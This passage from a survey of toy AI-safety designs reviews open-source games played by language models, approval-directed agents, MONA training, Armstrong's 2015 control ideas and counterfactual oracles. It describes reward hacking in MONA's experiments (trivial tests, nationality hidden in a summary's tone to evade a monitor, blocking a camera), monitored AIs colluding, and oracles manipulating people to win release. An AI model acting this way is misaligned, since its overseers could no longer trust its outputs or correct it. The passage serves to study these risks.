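People have also held tournaments between programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open 2013 tournament, attempts to analyse opponents' code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code, which has revived interest in such games.

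*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from an existing library, and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled. These results are impressive, but nobody had written the programs to deceive the model reading them, whereas FairBot's guarantee holds even against an opponent designed to exploit it.

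Instances of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, each instance submitted a program that played ten rounds, and it could read the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some instances were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

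The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they soon became simpler and mostly responded to the opponent's past moves. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over a population. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. These results are weak evidence about FairBot's kind of cooperation, because players in a repeated game can reward and punish each other without reading any code.

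In Glass's game, strategies are short documents in ordinary English instead of code. One player has 60 units and either splits them equally with a second player or keeps everything, and this choice can depend on the second player's document. Glass used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read both documents and determine which choice the first player's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. "Mirror", which shares only with players that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing earned 48.1 and always taking earned 40.4. Two other models matched 79 and 78 of Claude's 81 decisions.

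In discussing dominance, Glass acknowledges that the ranking depends on which nine strategies he entered. Mirror differs from FairBot more basically in how it plays against itself. Sharing and taking are both consistent with Mirror's rule, and the model's output was sharing. Löb's theorem guarantees that FairBot cooperates with itself, but Mirror's result, as Glass observes, depends on the judge. A model that favored sharing less could therefore have produced the opposite outcome from the same documents.

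### The dispute over its use for alignment

The mathematics has held up well. Other researchers have extended the central result to bounded agents and checked it by machine. Later papers also use FairBot, sometimes under another name. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the FairBot proof in an appendix. Critch and colleagues call their bounded version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". There is less agreement about whether this work helps with alignment.

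Critch argued in 2016 that AI systems may come to reason about each other's design, and that researchers should work out the consequences beforehand. He compared this to Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence, which began with simple games. In 2022 he and his colleagues drew a lesson for institutions as well as software. They argued that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt FairBot's policy of cooperating once it knows the other side will, because two organisations with CUPOD's policy could reason themselves into conflict. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the approach promising for the safety of systems with many agents.

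Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "In a word, no, not yet", mainly because real agents don't exchange source code with perfect reliability. Glass goes further and calls it "hopeless in practice" to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. Duclaux and colleagues, who work on the theory themselves, say it needs much more work before it applies to realistic safety problems, especially to extend it from toy programs to large neural networks.

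Critch's argument is a good reason to study these games, given how often experts have guessed the outcomes wrong, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build a useful FairBot. A useful FairBot would need proofs about how its opponent will behave, and the experiments with language models relied instead on a reading of the opponent's strategy that could be wrong.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in a workshop version of the original paper, presented full access to source code as the limiting case of the partial information that real agents have about each other. Duclaux and colleagues studied agents with only partial information. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, where neither player reads the other's code. An AI could make such a change by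 behaving well on every test input but differently elsewhere.

They also simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, and varied how much of its uncertainty about an opponent's identity each program could remove. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, removing 47% of the uncertainty led every population to defect, while removing 48% led to full cooperation in every population. The exact threshold depends on the choice of programs and signals.

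Duclaux and colleagues see that cooperation as the danger. Some safety methods have one AI system monitor another or argue against it, and these methods fail if the two collude. Agents that can verify each other's intentions, as FairBot does, would be well placed to collude. The 2014 paper treated mutual cooperation as desirable, and it is for the two players, but people relying on one AI to report another would want the AIs to defect.

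## Approval-directed agents: acting as an overseer would rate highly

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot paper, suggests that a useful agent might not need goals of its own. He imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

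A later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, states the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* good upon reflection. The design still uses an "arg max", but V scores the action as the operator sees it, whereas a utility function scores its consequences.

Suppose Arthur runs a paperclip factory where a counter reports the day's output. It has four options, with these invented numbers:

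| Action | Counter's reading | Paperclips made | Hugh's expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the machine as usual | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Replace a worn gear first | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0.8 |
| Run the steps in an odd order that works for reasons Hugh can't follow | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0.3 |
| Rewire the counter | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the counter's reading would rewire the counter. If its designers had somehow given it the right utility function, it would choose the odd order instead. Arthur replaces the gear, which avoids the disaster but makes 200 fewer paperclips than the best plan. Christiano accepted this loss. Arthur acts on a plan only if it looks good to both Arthur and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

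In return, he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rated carelessly out of apathy, Arthur would work carelessly, whereas a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error. This is probably true when Hugh's errors are small and random. But Hugh's rating is a proxy too, and Arthur favours actions that Hugh overrates by picking the highest-rated action.

### Objections to the sketch

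One objection is that if Arthur, the agent, is never better than Hugh, his overseer, Hugh might as well do the work himself. Christiano replied that Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after hours of thought, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also judge much smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore instead of his final moves, and many sensible small choices might add up to better chess than Hugh plays. However, Arthur's predictions about Hugh's deliberation are hard to check because that deliberation never takes place.

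Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for staying put and 0 for driving into the river. Arthur would then stay put, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

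Arthur might also fool Hugh. If it could present rewiring the counter as routine recalibration, and Hugh would rate that 0.9, Arthur would do it. Christiano considered a version in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters after Arthur acts. He thought Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings, because it only predicts what Hugh will say and doesn't choose actions in order to change it. But somebody else might enter fraudulent ratings, and Arthur could start acting on them as soon as it expected them. In the worst case, those actions would themselves give the intruder access.

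Christiano took most seriously the objection that goal-directed planning might return inside the agent. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need to plan, for example by running a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. Christiano proposed making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. A step that exploits an error in Hugh's ratings would then be unattractive, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the reasoning behind it. But approval can't cover every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number between two registers itself requires moving numbers between registers. At some level Arthur has to just follow its code, as a goal-directed program does.

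The answer also depends on designers controlling the agent's internal steps. Christiano acknowledged that it would not work if they found the agent by searching through black boxes for one that behaved well. An agent that earned approval in every test might pursue something else afterwards, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it. He thought such a search unlikely, but that now looks wrong because developers produce language models by something close to it. They adjust a large network until its outputs score well, without designing the steps in between.

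### Amplification and learned rewards

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, another of Christiano's posts, takes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm as given and asks how a system built on it could remain helpful as it became more capable. His later research agenda, iterated amplification, tries to strengthen the overseer along with the agent. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes a cycle:

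1. Start with an agent weak enough for people to oversee.
2. Amplify it, by running it for much longer or having many copies work together.
3. Train a new agent with the amplified group as overseer. The new agent should be stronger than the original but much weaker than the group.
4. Repeat the process with the new agent.

If the cycle works, the overseer is always more capable than the agent in training. Because thorough checks take a lot of resources, the group does them at random and punishes deception severely. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by deceiving the group, and the group audits 1% of its actions. The penalty must then exceed 99 points for deception to lose points on average. If an audit catches only one deception in ten, the penalty must exceed 999 points, and if audits never catch any, no penalty is enough. The scheme therefore depends on getting agents to explain their reasoning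 in a way the overseer can check, which the FAQ describes as a major open problem.

Well-meaning agents can also fail as a group. In the FAQ's example, some agents try to raise YouTube's revenue by setting a target for views, and others meet the target by counting every view three times. Another open question was how to amplify agents without introducing such failures.

There is good evidence that amplification grew out of the 2014 sketch. The FAQ says the agent learns to optimise for people's short-term approval and refers readers to *Approval-directed agents*. The sketch had suggested using one approval-directed system to build a more effective successor.

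The connection to learning rewards from human comparisons is looser. In 2017 Christiano and five co-authors trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short clips of an agent's behaviour, then trained the agent to score well on it. One version of Arthur also learns to predict Hugh's ratings from labelled examples. But the 2017 agent maximised its total reward over time, so it could learn to act now in order to score well later, which Arthur's rule excludes. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is closer to the sketch, because nothing that happens later in the conversation affects a reply's score. Christiano worked on both the sketch and the 2017 paper, so some influence is plausible, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish it.

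### MONA's training rule

In January 2025, a team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method that they could test against ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. *MONA* cites Christiano's 2014 post, and in an accompanying blog post Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that they drew on his proposals for approval-directed agents. The idea had also spread as "process-based supervision", a name Holden Karnofsky used when writing about it. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a sceptical discussion, reports that Karnofsky got the idea mainly from Christiano.

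MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take more than one step, such as disabling a sensor now in order to cheat later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected total of all later rewards

The second term gives it a reason to set up later cheating. MONA replaces that term with an overseer's approval *A*, so the agent maximises

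*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the system records each state and action.
2. The overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without checking what it actually led to.
3. The system cuts the record into single steps and adds the overseer's score to any immediate reward.
4. A standard algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier ones.

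Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, with invented rewards for each step. The agent gets 0.9 for correct tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. It then gets 0.7 for the program if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.9 counts when the agent is trained to write tests, so it gains nothing by making them trivial.

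Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

The agent can still act with the long term in view. If *A* is the total reward that an expert would collect after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If *A* is the total that an ideal maximiser would collect, the agent behaves like an ideal maximiser. But an ideal maximiser hacks a flawed reward, so MONA's safety comes from using the foresight of an overseer who wouldn't think of the hack or wouldn't approve of it.

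### MONA's experiments

The first experiment used the test-writing task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and 649 training problems. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to be a bad programmer. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests that neither agent had seen. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

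In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

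The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while rarely triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom it should reject, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

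The third experiment used a gridworld based on a 2015 forum post by Stuart Armstrong. The agent should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the run. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took final figures from the team's released data:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
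|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA stopped the cheating even in an agent that began by cheating every time. However, the researchers calculated the approval scores from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the result shows that the training rule works with an excellent overseer but not how to get one. When they added noise to the scores, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, and looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

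The two language-model experiments are stronger evidence for the training rule, because both methods received the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted. However, ordinary training led to cheating in all three tasks. In a fourth task, a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary agents to learn to collude, but the agents never settled into collusion, so the task could not show whether MONA prevents it.

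### What the overseer may look at

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. A fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the model that wrote the summary received that decision's score. The writing model gained nothing from its own later decisions, but the hack returned because approval now depended on outcomes. The model soon learned to influence the copy by hiding nationality in the summary's tone.

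This is a reason not to let the overseer use hindsight, which Christiano's 2014 sketch listed among the resources Hugh might use when rating an action. MONA's overseer has to judge by foresight alone, although it can spend months on research or ask the agent to explain itself.

Restricting the overseer in this way can keep the agent from learning useful behavior. In the loan task, the lost 0.6 of reward came from using nationality, so that loss is not a problem. But MONA would also give the agent no reason to include a legitimate fact in its summary if the overseer didn't see why it mattered. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it, and a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. They advised developers not to use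 MONA on the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

A commenter on the blog post worried that long training would produce actions that impressed the judges without accomplishing anything. One of the researchers replied that an overseer might approve a wrong click while an agent was booking a restaurant, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. That reply is reasonable for obvious mistakes, but an overseer who can't recognise an error will approve it repeatedly. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In some runs of the programming task, the agent wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test.

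Heath tried replacing the ideal overseer in the gridworld with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the difference served as the approval score. The best agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. The second classifier also needs labelled examples of hacking, whereas MONA was supposed to work even when nobody could recognise a hack.

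### Which parts survived

Researchers have formalised the sketch and now use its central idea under another name, MONA. In MONA, an action still earns credit for how good it looks in advance. The hypothetical Hugh, who thinks for hours about each choice, has mostly been replaced by a person or model that gives real scores during training, and the agent then acts on what it has learned. Arthur was supposed to handle an unforeseen situation by working out what Hugh would say about it. A MONA agent does not do this, so its behaviour in such situations depends on how well its training generalises.

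MONA also dropped approval of the agent's internal steps. It scores the agent's actions and writing, not the computation that produced them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge, citing Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of short-sighted training, that an agent might still reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to them. Training would not reward this, but it might happen to select agents that think this way. Christiano had called whether goals would re-emerge inside the agent probably the most important question for follow-up, and MONA's experiments did not test for it.

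## What became of sixteen designs from one 2015 retreat

People remember the designs above because something came of them, even if it was only an instructive failure. These designs can't show how often a sketch succeeds, because the ones that led nowhere are missing. Estimating that takes a complete batch, like the one Armstrong posted in March 2015 after spending two days alone on what he called an "AI control retreat". *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) lists the sixteen main ideas from the retreat. He later thought a few three-hour sessions would have worked better. He had posted all sixteen ideas on LessWrong by 27 March, whatever their quality, and asked readers to attack them.

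### Eight stock objections

Armstrong began by listing the replies that people usually give when they dismiss a new proposal for controlling AI:

1. The AI is much smarter than us.
2. The proposal isn't well defined.
3. The AI or an outsider can hack the setup, and adding restrictions encourages the AI to hack them instead of obeying them.
4. The agent will resist changes.
5. An AI can manipulate, hack or seduce people.
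6. The design isn't stable when the agent rewrites itself or creates subagents.
7. Unrestricted search is dangerous.
8. The agent has dangerous goals or will develop them.

He then tried to answer as many of these objections as he could, looking for a design that would overcome each one. He also kept to a rule that nobody should expect a system to behave "nicely" unless someone has defined nice behaviour and programmed it in. Several of the resulting ideas are named after the objection they address, such as "anti-seduction" and "detecting subagents".

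One reader thought the list made it too easy to dismiss ideas. An AI that ends up much smarter than people will probably pass through stages where it isn't, so safeguards that work only on weaker systems are still worth having. Several imperfect safeguards can also help if they don't all fail for the same reason. On this view, an idea can be useful even if one of the eight objections applies to it.

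### The sixteen ideas

Armstrong ranked the first seven ideas in this table as the most important or most developed. The table leaves out five entries he added to the list later.

| Idea | What it proposed | Later work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Pascaline agent | Stop tiny chances of huge payoffs from dominating decisions | A satisficer version, April 2015 | Not traced |
| Anti-restriction-hacking | Build an agent whose behaviour gives no clue to the rule it is under | Anti-seduction (below) | Refuted |
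| Creating a satisficer | Let an agent with an unrelated goal veto the satisficer's design | None found | Refuted |
| Crude measures | Use a rough test to pick a goal that scores well but not best | None found | Dormant |
| False miracles | Make an agent act as if a nearly impossible event had happened | Counterfactual oracle, 2017 | Formalised |
| Intelligence modules | Split an AI into parts with one job each | Reports by Eric Drexler | Pursued |
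| Models as definitions | Define concepts by an AI's own models of the world | None found | Not traced |
| Anti-seduction | Extend anti-restriction-hacking to human assessors | None found | Not traced |
| Closest stable alternative | Ask what an unstable agent would turn into | Armstrong's 2017 posts on non-maximisers | Pursued |
| Consistent Plato | Tie an agent's penalty to an ideal calculation that it can't alter | None found | Dormant |
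| Defining a proper satisficer | List how a modest agent should behave | Creating a satisficer (above) | Dormant |
| Detecting subagents | Spot a powerful agent by its effect on the world | Armstrong's posts up to 2020 | Pursued |
| Resource gathering and pre-corriged agent | Model an agent that gathers resources before it learns its goal | Used in discussing other retreat ideas | Not traced |
| Time-symmetric discount rate | Discount the past and the future alike | None found | Not traced |
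| Values at compile time | Take an AI's values from the time people built it | None found | Not traced |
| What I mean | Get an AI to follow the intended meaning of an instruction | None found | Not traced |

The count is based on later posts that link to an idea or to the index, and on later papers that use the same mechanism. "Pursued" means somebody kept working on the question without settling it. The later history of the seven ideas marked "not traced" is unknown, so some of them may have led to something.

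By this count, researchers formalised one idea, refuted two, pursued three and left three dormant. The other seven are untraced, so the success rate could be anywhere from one to eight in sixteen. It is probably near the low end, because theorems and experiments usually lead to papers that are easy to find. But a paper doesn't always cite the sketch it grew out of, so a success could be missing from the count.

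The batch is also a small sample of one experienced researcher's work, and the ideas are not independent. For instance, three of the untraced ones ("models as definitions", "values at compile time" and "what I mean") build on "intelligence modules". It would be a mistake to apply the rate to toy designs in general.

LessWrong readers' scores gave some indication of which idea would last. A later copy of *New(ish) AI control ideas* shows false miracles with the highest score of the sixteen, 19 points. Crude measures came second with 16, but apparently nobody developed it.

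### The two ideas with "big doubts"

Armstrong soon noted "big doubts about this approach" on two of his top seven ideas, one of which was anti-restriction-hacking. *Restrictions that are hard to hack* introduces it with a child whose parent wants quiet and will look in briefly at midnight. The child can play quietly all evening, or make as much noise as it likes and stop for two minutes around midnight. An observer could work out the rule from the two minutes of silence, but not from an evening of quiet play. Armstrong therefore proposed having one AI design another whose behaviour would give an observer as little information as possible about its restrictions.

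Armstrong found the flaw himself. If the restriction is that all paperclips must contain gold, an AI could aim for paperclips of a certain commercial value and end up choosing gold as the best material. It could also leave its iron unpurified, so that each paperclip contains a few stray atoms of gold. Both approaches seem to satisfy the restriction, but they lead to very different behaviour. A commenter added that the method seemed no better than giving the AI an unknown requirement to satisfy, and Armstrong replied that he no longer saw much potential in it.

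The other idea was to create a satisficer for a goal *u* and let an agent with an unrelated goal *v* veto its design. The satisficer is meant to leave the expected value of *v* almost unchanged, whatever *v* is. Armstrong thought this would protect people, because killing or lobotomising everyone would leave nobody to oppose an agent maximising *v*. That would make the agent's task much easier and so change the expected value of *v*.

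Jessica Taylor replied that the satisficer could avoid a veto by using a lottery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *v* is expected to be 50 if the satisficer is never built, 100 if a maximiser of *v* takes over the world, and 0 if a minimiser of *v* does. The satisficer could toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the world. The expected value of *v* is still 50, so the other agent has no reason to veto the plan. The maximiser and minimiser can also both care slightly about *u*, so the satisficer's own goal does well too. Taylor argued that a single lottery could cover almost every *v* the designer considers possible, with the odds adjusted for each. The winner would then almost certainly have a goal far from human values. Taylor thought the proposal might still work if human values were likely enough to be among the goals considered. A gamble between extremes also defeated Armstrong's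 2017 design for agents that aim at a range.

### Ideas that stalled

In *Crude measures*, Armstrong tried to rescue proposals that rely on a single appealing quality, such as complexity or respect. He compared them to the way politicians got the atomic bomb, by giving scientists money without understanding the physics. That worked only because the right scientists existed, and it would have failed twenty years earlier. To make such a method safer for AI, he suggested generating many utility functions about as complex as human values. A rough test, such as the approval of simulated humans, would then score an AI built to maximise each one. The designers would choose a function that scored just above some threshold, because the highest scorer would be the most likely to have exploited a flaw in the test. This is close to the reasoning behind quantilizers, but Armstrong's version put no limit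 on the harm the chosen function could do.

*Consistent Plato* (2015) warns that a low-impact agent could evade its penalty if it calculates the penalty by estimating what a more powerful AI would conclude from the evidence. The agent could rewrite that AI's reasoning so that the penalty comes out low. It could also improve all its predictions except those about the penalty, and use its greater intelligence to get round the penalty. Armstrong suggested treating both AIs' estimates as approximations to one ideal calculation that nobody can change. The post received no comments.

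Armstrong hoped "closest stable alternative" would start a line of research. *Closest stable alternative preferences* proposes that, when a design turns out to be unstable, researchers should ask what it would turn into and whether they would want that. His early findings were discouraging, because a satisficer could turn into almost anything, and an agent that roughly maximised *u* might turn into a maximiser of something else. In July 2015 he described a related danger in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. If somebody revises their moral views until those views are perfectly consistent, the views themselves determine when the process stops, so an early mistake can make it stop in the wrong place. An agent that rewrites itself until it is stable has the same problem.

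The proposal to detect subagents led to more work but no solution. *Detecting agents and subagents* observes that an agent could be hidden in the movements of the solar system, where nobody would know what to look for, but that a superintelligent agent with a major effect on the world should be easier to detect. For example, if half the sky is suddenly being optimised for space colonisation, an AI is probably behind it. By September, *The subagent problem is really hard* was calling subagents "the core failure of many ideas for AI control". Armstrong continued with *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) and returned to the topic in 2020.

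Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) separately offered a formal definition of an agent, based on causal models, in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*. But *Defining agents*, an undated research page, lists as an open problem a formal test for whether a system contains an agent, and where.

*Intelligence modules* credits Eric Drexler, whose account was then unpublished, with the proposal to divide an AI into separate modules for its goals, probability estimates, world model and so on. The main risk is that a module may contain more than it should. For example, a language module could turn out to be a general intelligence with the goal of understanding language. Drexler's remedy was to make each module as short as possible for its job. Armstrong also suggested giving the module to an AI with the opposite goal, to check whether changing a few bits would make it useful to that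 AI. Drexler later published work on related ideas, but that work doesn't count as a success for the retreat because he had the idea first.

### How a false miracle works

The one idea that researchers formalised is a trick for getting an AI to act as if something were true without giving it a false belief. Let *X* be an event that the AI can't influence and that almost certainly won't happen. The designers give the AI a utility of *u* if *X* happens and a constant *C* if it doesn't. Its expected utility is then

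P(not *X*) × *C* + P(*X*) × E(*u* | *X*)

The AI can't change the first term or P(*X*), so it can only try to increase E(*u* | *X*). Suppose *X* has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the AI can choose between two plans that would be worth 5 and 8 if *X* happened. Their expected utilities differ by only about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, but a maximiser picks the better plan however small the difference is, so the AI plans for *X* even though *X* is almost certain not to happen.

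In Armstrong's example, an "ON" signal travels along a wire, and *X* is what he called a thermodynamic miracle, a freak fluctuation of heat that overwrites the signal. Before the signal arrives, the AI prepares for a world where it doesn't. If the AI then sees "ON" arrive, it still cares only about worlds with a miracle, and the only such worlds left are those where the fluctuation happened to write "ON" again. From then on, the AI acts like an ordinary agent that has seen the signal arrive, so the pretence lasts only until it observes the outcome.

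The trick is related to utility indifference, but it makes the AI indifferent to everything that happens in the real world. A commenter warned that the AI would sacrifice anything in worlds without the miracle for the slightest gain in worlds with it. An AI running in a sealed box, for example, would presumably still try to get out.

Armstrong used the trick in several of his other ideas to describe how an agent would behave if a restriction were absent, or if a module were going to be connected to a different AI.

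### The counterfactual oracle

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still influence the world, because people act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer to any question.

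Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about some quantity *F* that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. It does so with a small probability, and this is called an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the system gives the oracle a reward of 0 and shuts it down, and only then do people read the answer.
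4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what *F* turns out to be and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best answer is the true expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by answering with E(*F* | erasure), its forecast for a world where nobody reads the answer.

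This removes the oracle's motive to manipulate people, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read the answer, the reward is already fixed at 0.

The oracle has the same structure as a false miracle, with a constant payoff in the usual case and a normal one in the rare case. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't cite the 2015 post, but the oracle very likely grew out of it, since the two share an author and a mechanism. Armstrong's index also lists a June 2015 post called "An Oracle standard trick", so he was already working on oracles three months after the retreat. The important change was to replace the miracle with an event that sometimes happens, because developers can then train a system on it.

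Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased and nobody read it, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

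An oracle rewarded for being right about what actually happens would instead predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This is a perfectly accurate self-fulfilling prophecy. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy, and its error fell to zero only when nobody read its answers. The experiment illustrates which question the oracle answers, but it doesn't test resistance to manipulation, since the network could only output a number and had no way to escape.

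### What the oracle leaves unsolved

An oracle's forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is most useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, if the oracle forecasts heavy flood damage, officials can build defences.

This works only if officials do nothing special after an erasure. Suppose that whenever the first oracle's answer was erased, they would ask a second oracle and build defences on its advice. The first oracle is rewarded only in those cases, when the defences would limit the damage, so it would forecast light damage. On an ordinary day, officials would read that forecast and build nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure.

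Somebody also has to be able to check the answer when nobody has acted on it. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must be willing to try it after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. The automatic scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate. Training is slow because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If 1% of answers are erased, developers get one training example for every hundred questions. The proof assumes that the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question, which training might not ensure.

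Some questions make sense only if people act on the answer, such as which research project to fund. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. The funders could support the project it picks along with a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. But people always read this oracle's answers, so it can still make self-fulfilling prophecies. Splitting a long answer between two such oracles is also risky. Even if five bits are safe, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, unless people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

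Later researchers restated the counterfactual oracle in more general terms. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as a diagram of two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The diagram has no path from the real world's state to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state. In the 2021 paper on counterfactual planning, erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads the forecast.

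## How a funder and its reviewers judged MIRI's agent research

Funders have to judge research like Armstrong's sixteen ideas long before anyone can count what became of it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, tried to judge MIRI's research by asking MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and recruiting twelve people to assess them. Four were its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

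### The five results

None of the five was a toy agent design like the quantilizer. They all belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which is mostly theory about how an ideal agent should reason. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* treats this as a separate problem from making agents tolerant of human error, the area that includes corrigibility. The five results were:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got a proof-checking system to reason about its own proofs. They had in mind software that installs a new version of itself only after checking that the new version is safe.
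- *Inductive Coherence*, on giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A sensible reasoner might give probability 1/10 to the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7, although standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on predicting results that take longer and longer to arrive, as the results of long computations do.
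- An unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors".
- An unpublished result called logical induction, which MIRI presented in person to Dewey and Christiano. No outside reviewer saw it.

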